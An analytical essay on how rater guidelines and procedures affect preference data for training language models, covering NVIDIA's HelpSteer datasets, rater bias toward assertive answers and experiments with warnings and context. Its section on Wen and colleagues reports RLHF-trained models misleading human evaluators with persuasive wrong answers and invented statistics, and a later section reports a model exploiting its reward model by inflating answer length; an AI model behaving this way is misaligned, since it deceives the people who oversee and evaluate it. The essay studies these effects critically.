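NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is probably the fullest public record of ratings made under successive versions of a guideline. NVIDIA released datasets in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and published the rater instructions for all three. Between 2023 and 2024, raters' helpfulness scores became much less correlated with their verbosity scores and more correlated with their correctness scores. NVIDIA concluded that verbosity was influencing raters less. But the 2024 guidelines barely changed the scoring rules on length, and the prompts, models and number of raters changed at the same time.

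### What the rewrite changed

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) worried that models could learn to favour longer answers merely for their length, so they had raters give each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A verbosity score of 4 means only that the answer is long, whether from repetition or useful detail. Redundant text counted against coherence, but the helpfulness scale had no rule about padding.

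*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scales and most of their wording. The descriptions of the helpfulness levels are nearly identical in the two guidelines. The main additions were checkboxes for problems such as incorrect, irrelevant or missing information and repetition. Raters also had to state how confident they were in each correctness score, and to choose "not confident" when they couldn't verify something important. Under a new rule, they had to score an answer that declined for lack of internet access above one that made up facts. Most of these changes concern accuracy.

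In one printed example from 2024, the longer answer does get a lower helpfulness rating. The user asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence saying that there are none gets 3, though both get 4 for correctness. The full sentence also ignores the requested form, so the lower rating may have nothing to do with length.

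The clearest new rule against padding was in separate instructions for ranking. After scoring two answers, the 2024 raters ranked them using the priority order that penalised unnecessary verbosity and broke ties in favour of the shorter answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected these rankings alongside the scores but published them later. Raters who knew the ranking rules may also have applied them when scoring helpfulness, although the scoring guideline contained no instruction to do so.

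### A weaker link between verbosity and helpfulness

The two papers give these figures for the finished datasets:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity score | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with length in characters | 0.1951 | 0.0845 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Standard deviation of verbosity | 0.93 | 0.76 |
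| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Average verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Average length in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Raters per answer | 1 | 3 to 5 |

The datasets contain about 37,000 and 21,000 scored answers, so chance can't plausibly explain the differences. They could come from a change in the raters or in the answers.

Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fall for verbosity to the raters and the rise in correctness to the answers. Stronger models had made nearly every answer coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4), so accuracy had more influence on which answers were helpful. The answers could also explain the fall for verbosity.

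### How much the spread of scores explains

Verbosity scores varied less in 2024, which by itself weakens a correlation. If every answer were equally verbose, verbosity couldn't predict helpfulness at all. Statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, known as range restriction:

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation in the narrower data, *u* is the wider standard deviation divided by the narrower one, and *r′* is the estimated correlation if the spread had been wider. For verbosity, *u* is 0.9287/0.7571, or about 1.227, so

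$$r'=\frac{0.0600\times1.227}{\sqrt{1+0.0036\times0.505}}\approx0.074$$

Most of the gap remains whichever year's scores are corrected. The correction raises the 2024 figure only from 0.060 to 0.074, far below the 2023 figure of 0.2555. Giving the 2023 scores the narrower spread of 2024 instead lowers 0.2555 to about 0.21.

The correction assumes that helpfulness rises linearly with verbosity, with the same spread at every level of verbosity. It also assumes that the narrower dataset was selected from the wider one by verbosity alone. But the 2024 answers were new answers to new prompts, so the result is only a rough guide.

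A narrower range of lengths can't explain why the correlation with length in characters fell. The standard deviation of length grew from 427 characters in 2023 to 1,066 in 2024, which should have strengthened the correlation. With the 2023 spread, the 2024 correlation of 0.0845 would have been only about 0.034.

The wider spread of helpfulness scores matters more. In 2023, a single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers. In 2024, people wrote 5.9% of them, and the rest came from several generations of NVIDIA's models and an outside model, Mixtral. When answers differ more in other aspects of quality, verbosity accounts for a smaller share of the variation in helpfulness scores, even if each extra point of verbosity still goes with the same gain in helpfulness.

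The size of that gain is the slope *b* of the line relating helpfulness to verbosity. The correlation depends on the slope and on both standard deviations:

$$r=b\,\frac{s_{\text{verbosity}}}{s_{\text{helpfulness}}}$$

In 2023, the slope was about 0.27 points of helpfulness per point of verbosity (0.2555 × 0.9793/0.9287). With the same slope and the 2024 spreads, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.16 (0.27 × 0.7571/1.2703). The changes in spread can therefore account for about half of the correlation's fall from 0.26 to 0.06, without any change in how raters treated verbosity. The other half reflects a drop in the slope from 0.27 to 0.10.

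### Could the same raters have produced both figures?

The slope could also have dropped because the answers had become longer. An answer that is too short gains from more detail, while one that is already long enough doesn't. Suppose raters in both years followed the same curve, with helpfulness *H* highest at a verbosity *V* of 2.28, slightly above what the guideline calls "average length":

$$H=H_0-0.18\,(V-2.28)^2$$

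The slope of this curve is 0.36 × (2.28 − *V*), which is 0.27 at the 2023 average of 1.53 and 0.10 at the 2024 average of 2.00. If verbosity scores are spread evenly on either side of the average, these are also the slopes of the best-fitting straight lines. Raters with unchanged tastes could therefore have produced both results. The match doesn't prove that raters followed such a curve, because some curve of this kind will fit almost any two slopes.

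The tasks make this explanation plausible. The 2023 prompts averaged 2,492 characters, and many asked for a summary, a rewrite or information from a long document. The answers averaged only about 80 words, so an extra sentence could easily have supplied something the user needed. In 2024, more than 95% of the prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and the answers were three times as long.

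The 2023 data give another reason to doubt that raters used to favor verbosity and then stopped. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a regression to predict helpfulness from the other four scores, which together accounted for 73.0% of its variation. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525²), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together added only about 0.3 percentage points. Even under the old guideline, verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness once correctness was taken into account.

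The correlation between verbosity and correctness must have been roughly 0.3 in 2023 for the published figures to be consistent. Raters tended to give higher correctness scores to more verbose answers, and higher helpfulness scores to answers they considered correct. The more verbose answers may really have been more correct, or raters may have mistaken long answers for complete ones. The new guideline may have reduced such mistakes, but the published correlations can't show whether it did, because they are all with helpfulness.

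Using more raters may also have changed the correlations. When one person rates each answer, a generous rater who gives high scores on every scale makes verbosity and helpfulness rise together, even if that rater doesn't prefer long answers. Averaging several people's scores weakens this effect. It also removes some random error, which may have helped raise the correlation for correctness. But generous scoring can't explain why the correlation for length in characters fell, because a computer counts the characters.

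The scoring procedure changed as well. In 2023, raters scored each answer independently. In 2024, they scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, a change Wang and colleagues (2024) made to get more consistent scores. Seeing a short answer that covered everything might have made the padding in a longer one easier to notice. If so, the new procedure would have reduced length bias even without the rewritten guidelines.

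### Why agreement rose

During the 2024 project, agreement between raters on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706. NVIDIA used a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The company had clarified the rules with Scale AI, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns into account and how to score helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Neither example concerns length.

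NVIDIA and Scale AI also changed which scores they kept. If three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the answer, and NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed best. Scale AI removed annotations from raters it didn't trust and from those who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining scores still differed too much, which raised agreement between raters (kappa) to 0.791. In total, the two companies excluded about half of all annotations.

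Agreement rises automatically when NVIDIA keeps only the scores that agree most. Suppose three raters score an answer 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and two more score it 1 and 3. NVIDIA keeps 3, 3 and 4 and discards 0 and 1, even if the rater who gave 0 was the only one to notice a serious error.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw rankings from the same project. Keeping the three most similar rankings for each pair, and dropping pairs that still varied widely, raised it to 0.843. The raters and rules were the same, so selection alone added 0.35, more than the whole rise of 0.24 for helpfulness. The clarified rules may therefore have had no effect, though this comparison doesn't prove it because the two measures use different scales.

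In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those NVIDIA had left out. Three of the researchers had also worked on HelpSteer2, so the analysis isn't fully independent. The team compared the helpfulness scores each rater gave the two answers in a pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of pairs, leaving aside pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. Kappa was 0.389.

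They then read a sample of the disagreements to find the causes, and each disagreement could have more than one. Verbosity played a part in 44%, formatting in 32% and errors in 24%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was small, with 100 cases used to develop the categories and 50 more to check them. Still, raters working under the 2024 guideline evidently often had different preferences about length.

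Dropping disagreements would therefore have removed many cases where length mattered, which could have moved the published correlation in either direction. If most raters liked detail, NVIDIA would have discarded the scores of the few who didn't, and if only a minority liked it, NVIDIA would have discarded that minority's scores. Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings, so anyone can calculate the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness before filtering. A figure well above 0.06 would mean part of the apparent change came from the filter.

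### What raters wrote about their choices

The 2024 raters also explained their rankings in writing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues selected one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs, always from a rater whose preference matched the final one. They had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, judge whether each explanation discussed a given factor. It found stylistic factors in 5.9% of the explanations and sycophantic ones, such as agreement with the user's beliefs, in 1.4%. Earlier research had found that such factors substantially influence judgments, so NVIDIA took the low figures as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance had worked.

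The 5.9% is weak evidence about padding or formatting, because "stylistic" here covers qualities such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness. NVIDIA put conciseness, which came up in 19.7% of explanations, and structure, at 13.5%, in a separate group of factors close to its own criteria. The factor nearest to assertiveness was how authoritative an answer sounded, at 0.3%.

NVIDIA has published three very different figures for verbosity itself:

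| Method | Explanations that mention verbosity |
|---|---|
| Keyword count, 2024 | 4.0% |
| Language model, 2024 | 23.6% |
| Keyword count, 2025 | 46.5% |

The 2025 count comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who used the same printed list of words, including "concise", "detailed" and "longer". Their result is more than ten times the earlier one, and they don't explain why. They seem to have counted all 24,698 explanations instead of the selected 6,618, but that could hardly explain such a large difference, so the earlier figure of 4.0% looks much too low.

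None of these figures measures compliance, because they count comments like "too verbose", which follow the rule, together with praise like "comprehensive", which may reward length. To find out whether raters rewarded padding, NVIDIA would have had to separate praise for long answers from criticism of them, and then check whether the extra text was useful.

Wu's experiment suggests that even honest explanations can leave out what drove a choice. The HelpSteer2 raters had just scored both answers on NVIDIA's five criteria, so they had the approved reasons in mind. A rater drawn to a long answer would naturally call it "more complete". The language model could classify that as correctness, which it identified in 61.4% of explanations.

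The explanations also can't be compared with earlier ones, because the 2023 guideline didn't ask for any. NVIDIA's own figures describe what people wrote rather than what influenced their judgments, which is the subject of the research it cites.

### The 2025 guideline and its results

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues finally addressed padding in NVIDIA's helpfulness scale, describing a top-scoring answer as "to the point without any unnecessary information". They told raters that the verbosity score should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Raters were to penalise irrelevant detail under coherence and missing information under correctness. These instructions are clearer than those in either earlier scoring guideline.

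Keywords about verbosity appeared in 31.2% of raters' explanations, down from 46.5% in 2024. But the new guideline limited explanations to one or two sentences, and their average length fell from 483 to 215 characters. Keywords about correctness also fell, from 67.7% to 49.4%. The decline for verbosity probably reflects shorter explanations more than a change in what raters cared about.

The preferred answers were still longer on average, and they had more formatting:

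| Type of task | Extra length of preferred answers | Extra bold text in preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Science and mathematics | 10.6% | 43.3% |
| Coding | 19.4% | 64.7% |
| Languages other than English | 3.6% | 76.5% |

These averages can't separate a bias toward length from a fair preference for fuller answers. Under the coding guideline, for instance, raters were asked to check whether programs had enough comments, which add length. The averages do show that raters didn't favour short answers in general under the new wording.

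*RLHF Workflow* (2024), an outside source, gives average lengths for preference pairs made from the original 2023 HelpSteer scores. The preferred answers averaged 116.4 tokens and the rejected ones 89.3, a difference of 30%. On general tasks in 2025 the difference was only 8.7%, because answers had become more than three times as long while the absolute gap hardly changed. It was 27 tokens, or roughly 130 characters, in 2023 and about 145 characters in 2025. The pairs were also made differently, from scores given one answer at a time in 2023 and from direct comparisons in 2025.

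Small differences in the data may still have had large effects in training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant with a reward model built from the general, science and coding comparisons. On MT Bench, a set of test questions, its average answer grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters. When a user asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, the assistant added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. NVIDIA suspects that training exploited the raters' preference for longer answers, but also argues that beginners may find the extra material useful and others can skip it.

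Answers grew 26% longer with a reward model built from the 2024 rankings, and stayed about the same length with one built from the 2025 comparisons in other languages. NVIDIA selected the assistant with the very long answers after 430 training steps, and the other two after 100 and 90, so the first had much more time to exploit whatever its reward model scored highly. The differences in length therefore don't show that the 2025 guideline made raters favour length more than the 2024 one did.

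The choice of vendor can't fully explain why Scale AI's raters gave firmer verdicts than Translated's in 2025. Scale AI also managed the 2024 rankings, which clustered near the middle, as Translated's did in 2025.

The source of the prompts doesn't explain the difference either. Most of the 2024 prompts came from ShareGPT, as did most of the 2025 prompts for coding and for other languages, yet the coding raters gave firm verdicts. Scale AI may have trained its raters differently in 2025, or the answers may have differed more in quality. The guideline may also have contributed, because for the first time it tied the strength of a preference to the gap between helpfulness scores. Raters could call an answer "slightly better" only if the gap was at most one point.

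The rule that favours the shorter of two tied answers applies only when raters choose "slightly better", so raters who give firmer verdicts also use it less often. A vendor could weaken the rule without rewriting it by training its raters to avoid that label.

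## Do raters who are told to check facts still trust a confident answer?

Raters who were told to look facts up still trusted confident answers in the main experiment on this question, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). They marked the fewest factual errors in the most assertive answers, although the researchers found more errors in those answers than in ordinary or cautious ones. It is hard to tell how much the instruction helped, because nobody did the same task without it.

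### What the raters had to do

Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Prolific. For each request to a chatbot, a rater read two answers and ticked the errors in each from a list that included irrelevance, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and factual errors. The researchers asked raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately where possible, so that an accurate but irrelevant answer would be marked only as irrelevant. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

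A first experiment tested whether raters could judge each criterion separately, using 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some pairs, the researchers swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different request. The swap made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower rating over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it influence every later judgment.

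### The same requests in different tones

The second experiment varied how confident the answers sounded. The researchers added prompts before the requests, which raters never saw. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". A third asked for complex language and a fourth for simple language, while a baseline had no added prompt. Five models produced 1,500 answers in total. A separate group rated how assertive the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the prompts had worked.

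Raters then marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates. Each cell below gives the raters' figure first and the researchers' second.

| Tone | Factual errors | Misrepresents the request | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 3.2% / 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 1.2% / 10.5% |
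| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 2.3% / 4.2% |

The raters ranked the three tones by factual errors in the reverse of the researchers' order. They thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, although those were the most accurate.

The figures don't show what share of the errors raters caught, because raters and researchers may have marked different answers as wrong. The raters' figures also seem to cover all the answers, while the researchers checked only about 60 for each tone. If both rates applied to the same set of answers, raters could have caught at most 9% of the assertive answers with factual errors, 21% of the baseline ones and 57% of the cautious ones. The true shares would be lower if raters also marked some correct answers as wrong.

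Raters may have marked factual errors that weren't there, especially in the cautious answers. They had already marked errors in misplaced answers without good reason, and they gave the cautious answers the lowest scores for overall quality. Some of the 7.1% may therefore reflect dislike of hesitant answers, so the smaller gap doesn't show that raters checked cautious answers more carefully.

The samples were also small. The researchers' percentages fit 12 wrong answers out of 59 at baseline, 14 out of 57 for assertive answers and 6 out of 48 for cautious ones. The gap between raters and researchers was about 6 points wider for assertive answers than at baseline, which could easily be chance because the margin of error was roughly 15 points either way. The gap differed by 17 points between assertive and cautious answers, just outside the margin. Across the whole set, raters marked fewer errors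 in answers that sounded more assertive, whether or not a hidden prompt had made them so. That supports the pattern, but it is only a correlation.

The hidden prompts changed more than tone. The cautious prompt raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures above. (Including them made little difference to the conclusions.) The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer mistakes. Some were also odd. One model, given the cautious prompt and asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater might distrust that answer for reasons other than its hedging.

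### Errors that needed no search

An obvious explanation is that raters didn't look things up, though Hosking and colleagues don't report how often raters searched. They paid £0.60 per pair, and median earnings were over £13 an hour. These figures imply that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which is too little time to verify many facts.

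But skipped searches can't explain the table's other two columns, misrepresentation and repetition. Raters can catch a misleading summary by rereading the article, which is part of the request, and they can see repetition in the answer itself. Even so, raters marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. The second figure represents only about six answers, so it is weak evidence by itself. Together with the misrepresentation results, it suggests that a confident tone makes raters less suspicious in general, as well as less likely to search.

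People miss inconsistencies even when they have the source text and nobody has manipulated the tone. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a second review of 500 summaries that annotators had called consistent in an earlier dataset. A language model suggested possible errors, and people who reviewed the suggestions found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

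How Hosking and colleagues combined the marks probably lowered the raters' figures too. In the first experiment, four people judged each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. The second experiment used a similar method. A rater who looked up a date and found it wrong could be outvoted by three who hadn't looked it up. If each of four raters independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error, this method would record only about 22% of errors. The method was the same for every tone, so it can't explain the difference between them.

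### Does checking for errors change the overall verdict?

Companies train mostly on overall choices, so finding an error helps only if the rater lets it affect that choice. Hosking and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they had raters check each answer for errors and then give it an overall score. For nearly every type of error, those scores followed the error marks more closely than the scores from the group that never saw the list. The researchers call this a priming effect, in which looking for particular errors first makes them matter more in the final score.

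The trouble is that the same people supplied both the error marks and the scores in the first group. That could raise the correlation even if checking had no effect. Suppose a rater's mark for accuracy and overall score both depend on the answer's real quality *Q*, which everyone perceives alike, and on a personal impression *I*:

$$\text{mark}=0.5\,Q+0.5\,I_1+\text{noise} \qquad \text{score}=0.5\,Q+0.5\,I_2+\text{noise}$$

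Suppose *Q*, the impressions, the mark and the score each have a variance of 1. If different people give the mark and the score, the impressions *I*₁ and *I*₂ are unrelated and the correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the same people give both, the impressions are identical and add another 0.25, so the correlation doubles to 0.5 even though nobody has changed a score because of an error they found.

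The misplaced answers show that impressions did influence the error marks, so this is a serious alternative. A fairer test would compare both groups' scores with the researchers' own error marks.

The average scores for each source of answers are weak evidence of how checking affected ratings. They differed between the two groups by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale. Human-written reference answers, in which raters marked the most factual errors, fell from third to last among the five sources once raters had checked for errors, which fits the priming account. But scores for the model Falcon 40B fell slightly further, even though raters had marked the fewest factual errors in its answers.

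Among raters who scored quality without a list, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. That result may understate how much people care about accuracy, because the calculation relied on the other raters to identify factual errors, and they missed many.

### Evaluators who had the evidence in front of them

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people what they needed to check an answer, but little time. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

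The researchers compared answers from each model before and after RLHF. They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
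| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF with the first reward model, evaluators got 58.5% of all their verdicts on the reading task wrong, which is worse than chance. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. Some of those arguments contained invented statistics. One evaluator said they accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" showed that it was correct.

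Laziness doesn't explain the decline, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. One evaluator tested a program, as a guideline would ask, and it passed all four tests, which made it look correct even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

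Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the Chatbot Arena version and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with people.

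Their criticism undermines the claim about how models come to mislead, but evaluators still accepted more than 40% of wrong answers to the reading questions, even before the model was trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues didn't vary confidence separately from the quality of the argument, so their results apply to persuasive answers in general and don't show the effect of an assertive tone alone.

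### Later studies with search tools and specialists

The more recent studies don't vary assertiveness either, but they show how well people verify facts under better conditions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate after researching them online. Individual raters agreed with specially trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote agreed with them 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%.

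In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool reached 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. Spending more time on each rating may also have helped, since the first group completed about 25 ratings an hour, while the later groups, some of which had AI help, averaged 13.

The team also gave raters help on sentences where the AI rater had low confidence. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also misled them, even though the score was low for all these sentences and raters had read a warning that the verdict could be wrong. By the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence score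 reduced accuracy.

Comparing two long answers may be harder than judging one sentence. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) wrote factual errors into one of each pair of long answers. When three non-expert raters expressed a preference, they chose the answer without the added errors 76.8% of the time, but they called 18% of pairs ties. Counting each tie as half right lowers their accuracy to about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judges with web search reached about 80%.

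Even experts judged only 60.8% of test claims correctly in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which recruited PhD students to verify claims in AI-written research reports about their own specialities. Each student chose the reports they felt most confident about checking, and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The tests contained 143 claims with known answers, 120 of them with planted errors.

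Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The students missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even assuming they misjudged all 23 sound claims. They reported high confidence in their verdicts. The reports they checked came from systems such as OpenAI's and Google's research agents, and a single difficult claim could take hours to settle, so the task was much harder than most comparisons of chatbot answers.

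The students' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI verifiers, each stronger than the last. In the first round, students switched about four times in five when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their verdict about five times in six when they had been right and the AI was wrong. When both had been wrong, the students never corrected the verdict, though those claims may have been the hardest ones.

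This seems to conflict with the study by Jain and colleagues, where AI verdicts did harm. The results probably differ because following the AI helps only when it is more accurate than the raters. Huang and colleagues' first verifier was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, compared with the students' 61%. Jain and colleagues tested AI help on sentences where the AI was right only about 60% of the time and unaided raters did better.

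### What an instruction to verify achieved

None of these studies randomly assigned which raters were told to check facts, so none measures how much the instruction helps. Hosking's raters might have missed even more errors without it. The studies do show that people with the instruction, a search engine or a financial reason to be right still accepted many errors, as did specialists.

The evidence on confidence itself comes from one experiment with small samples and models from 2023. I think its main finding is probably right, because raters underestimated errors in assertive answers even when they didn't need to search. The size of the effect is much less certain, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, whatever the tone.

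If the finding holds, it is a problem for guidelines that put correctness first. At the rates Hosking and colleagues found, about 25 in 100 assertive answers would contain a factual error, but raters would mark down only about 2 for one. About 12 or 13 in 100 cautious answers would contain an error, and raters would mark down about 7. Even raters who followed the guidelines perfectly would then penalise cautious answers more often, and the preference data would teach the reward model that assertive answers are more accurate.

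## What happens when instructions or training are varied in an experiment?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, an experiment in which some raters are warned about length, tone or formatting before comparing AI answers and others compare the same answers without a warning. The closest studies either warned people about style in a different task or had them compare AI answers but varied something other than a warning. Several of these studies measured only whether people's scores changed, which is easier to achieve than a gain in accuracy.

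### A warning that style can mislead

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, came closest to testing a warning about style. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them five stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and others by GPT-3. The evaluators guessed which were which, so each judgment was either right or wrong.

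A first group of 390 evaluators had no training and did no better than chance. In a sample of their comments, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar or tone, and 25% concerned content. The researchers then tried three short kinds of training, each with 390 new evaluators:

- A written warning explained that repetition and factual accuracy could help identify machine text, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
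- Practice examples had people judge three passages, then showed them the right answer and an explanation.
- Paired examples did the same with a human and a machine passage side by side.

The table averages the results over the three kinds of text.

| Training | Correct judgments | Passages judged human | "Definitely" judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Written warning | 52% | 63% | 49% |
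| Practice examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Paired examples | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only the practice examples produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. The estimated effect of the written warning has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the warning may have done nothing or helped by as much as five points. The warning was also the easiest training to ignore, because it required no extra work.

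The paired examples mostly made evaluators more inclined to label passages as machine-written, and raised their confidence far more than their accuracy. Evaluators correctly identified about 50% of the machine passages, up from 36%. Assuming half the passages came from GPT-3, they also mistook roughly 45% of the human passages for machine text, up from 35%.

Practice examples also doubled the share of reasons about content, to 50%. Clark and colleagues didn't analyse comments from people who had read the written warning, so it's unclear whether the warning failed to draw their attention away from style or succeeded but left them with no better way to judge. Padding is easier to see than signs of machine authorship, so a warning about padding might work better than this one did.

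The comparison with untrained evaluators is imperfect because they took part in an earlier round, and random assignment didn't control for differences between the rounds. The researchers also rejected 18.6% of all participants, some for vague or copied explanations, so the results describe the more careful participants.

### Warnings about errors and bias

A warning can make readers' judgments more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), readers were warned about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of text that contained hallucinations, but not of genuine text. If it had only made readers more suspicious in general, it would have lowered both.

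This is encouraging for guidelines that put correctness first. But the warning was about errors in general, and the experiment didn't test whether it worked as well when the errors sounded confident. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study also knew they were looking for factual errors, and they marked the fewest in the most assertive answers.

Warning people about their own biases has also had some success. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of crowdwork research, describes an experiment in which Hube and colleagues asked crowdworkers making subjective judgments to consider opinions in society and keep their own biases out of the task. This reduced the bias. People may find a liking for long answers harder to notice in themselves than a political opinion, because liking a long answer can feel like recognising a thorough one.

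### Telling raters what the user needs

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gave evaluators more information about the user instead of a warning. The evaluators compared AI answers and were randomly assigned to conditions. The study's premise was that many questions leave out what an evaluator needs to know. For example, an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that lists only benefits could be fine for one user but unacceptable for another with high blood pressure. The researchers took 3,580 questions from existing test sets, and three AI models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context.

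One group of evaluators saw only the question and two answers. Another also saw follow-up questions with the user's replies, which could cover the length, format or level of detail the user wanted. These evaluators first checked whether each answer met each of the user's needs, then chose the better answer. In a third condition, the models received the same information before writing the answers. Three people judged each of 100 examples for three pairs of models in every condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

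With the extra information, agreement among people rose by about three to five percentage points. Reasons based on surface features such as style became five to seven points less common in explanations from both people and AI judges. But Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can give plausible reasons that have little to do with their choice. The questions also had no agreed right answer, so greater agreement doesn't mean that people chose better.

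The list of needs may have helped as much as the information in it, since working through a checklist before choosing also seems to have affected Hosking and colleagues' raters. Still, knowing that the user wants a quick overview lets a rater tell which paragraphs are padding, which a warning about length does not.

### An instruction to include "all and only" what matters

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested an instruction that should have discouraged padding. Crowdworkers from one pool judged summaries of 100 news articles under four procedures. The summaries came from twelve computer systems, whose average summary lengths ranged from 56 to 78 words. The table shows how strongly the systems' average scores correlated with the length of their summaries.

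| What the workers did | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Rated the summary without seeing the article | 0.83 |
| Read the article and considered whether the summary had "all and only the important aspects" | 0.88 |
| Rated how similar the summary was to a reference summary | −0.55 |
| Checked which facts from the reference summary it contained, with a later penalty for length | −0.30 |

The word "only" should have counted against padding, but longer summaries did about as well as when workers hadn't seen the article. (With just 12 systems, the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 means nothing.)

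Some of this preference may have been fair. In Liu and colleagues' published averages, systems with longer summaries also included more facts from the reference summaries (a correlation of about 0.76), so a worker checking for "all" the important points should have favoured them somewhat. But workers who hadn't seen the article couldn't know which points were important. Their scores still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of workers who had seen it, so the article and the instruction seem to have changed little.

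A small check on four workers suggests the same thing. Each worker's scores with the article correlated more strongly with that worker's own scores without it (0.40) than with other people's scores for the same task (0.19).

Comparing summaries with a reference reversed the preference for length, but this doesn't make the scores more accurate. The references averaged 55 words, fewer than the summaries from any of the 12 systems. Scoring summaries on their similarity to a short text favours short summaries, and longer references might have produced the opposite result. In a separate comparison of four models, GPT-3 came first under the first two procedures and last under the other two. Its summaries were as long as those of BART, an older model, so length can't explain why it beat BART under the first two.

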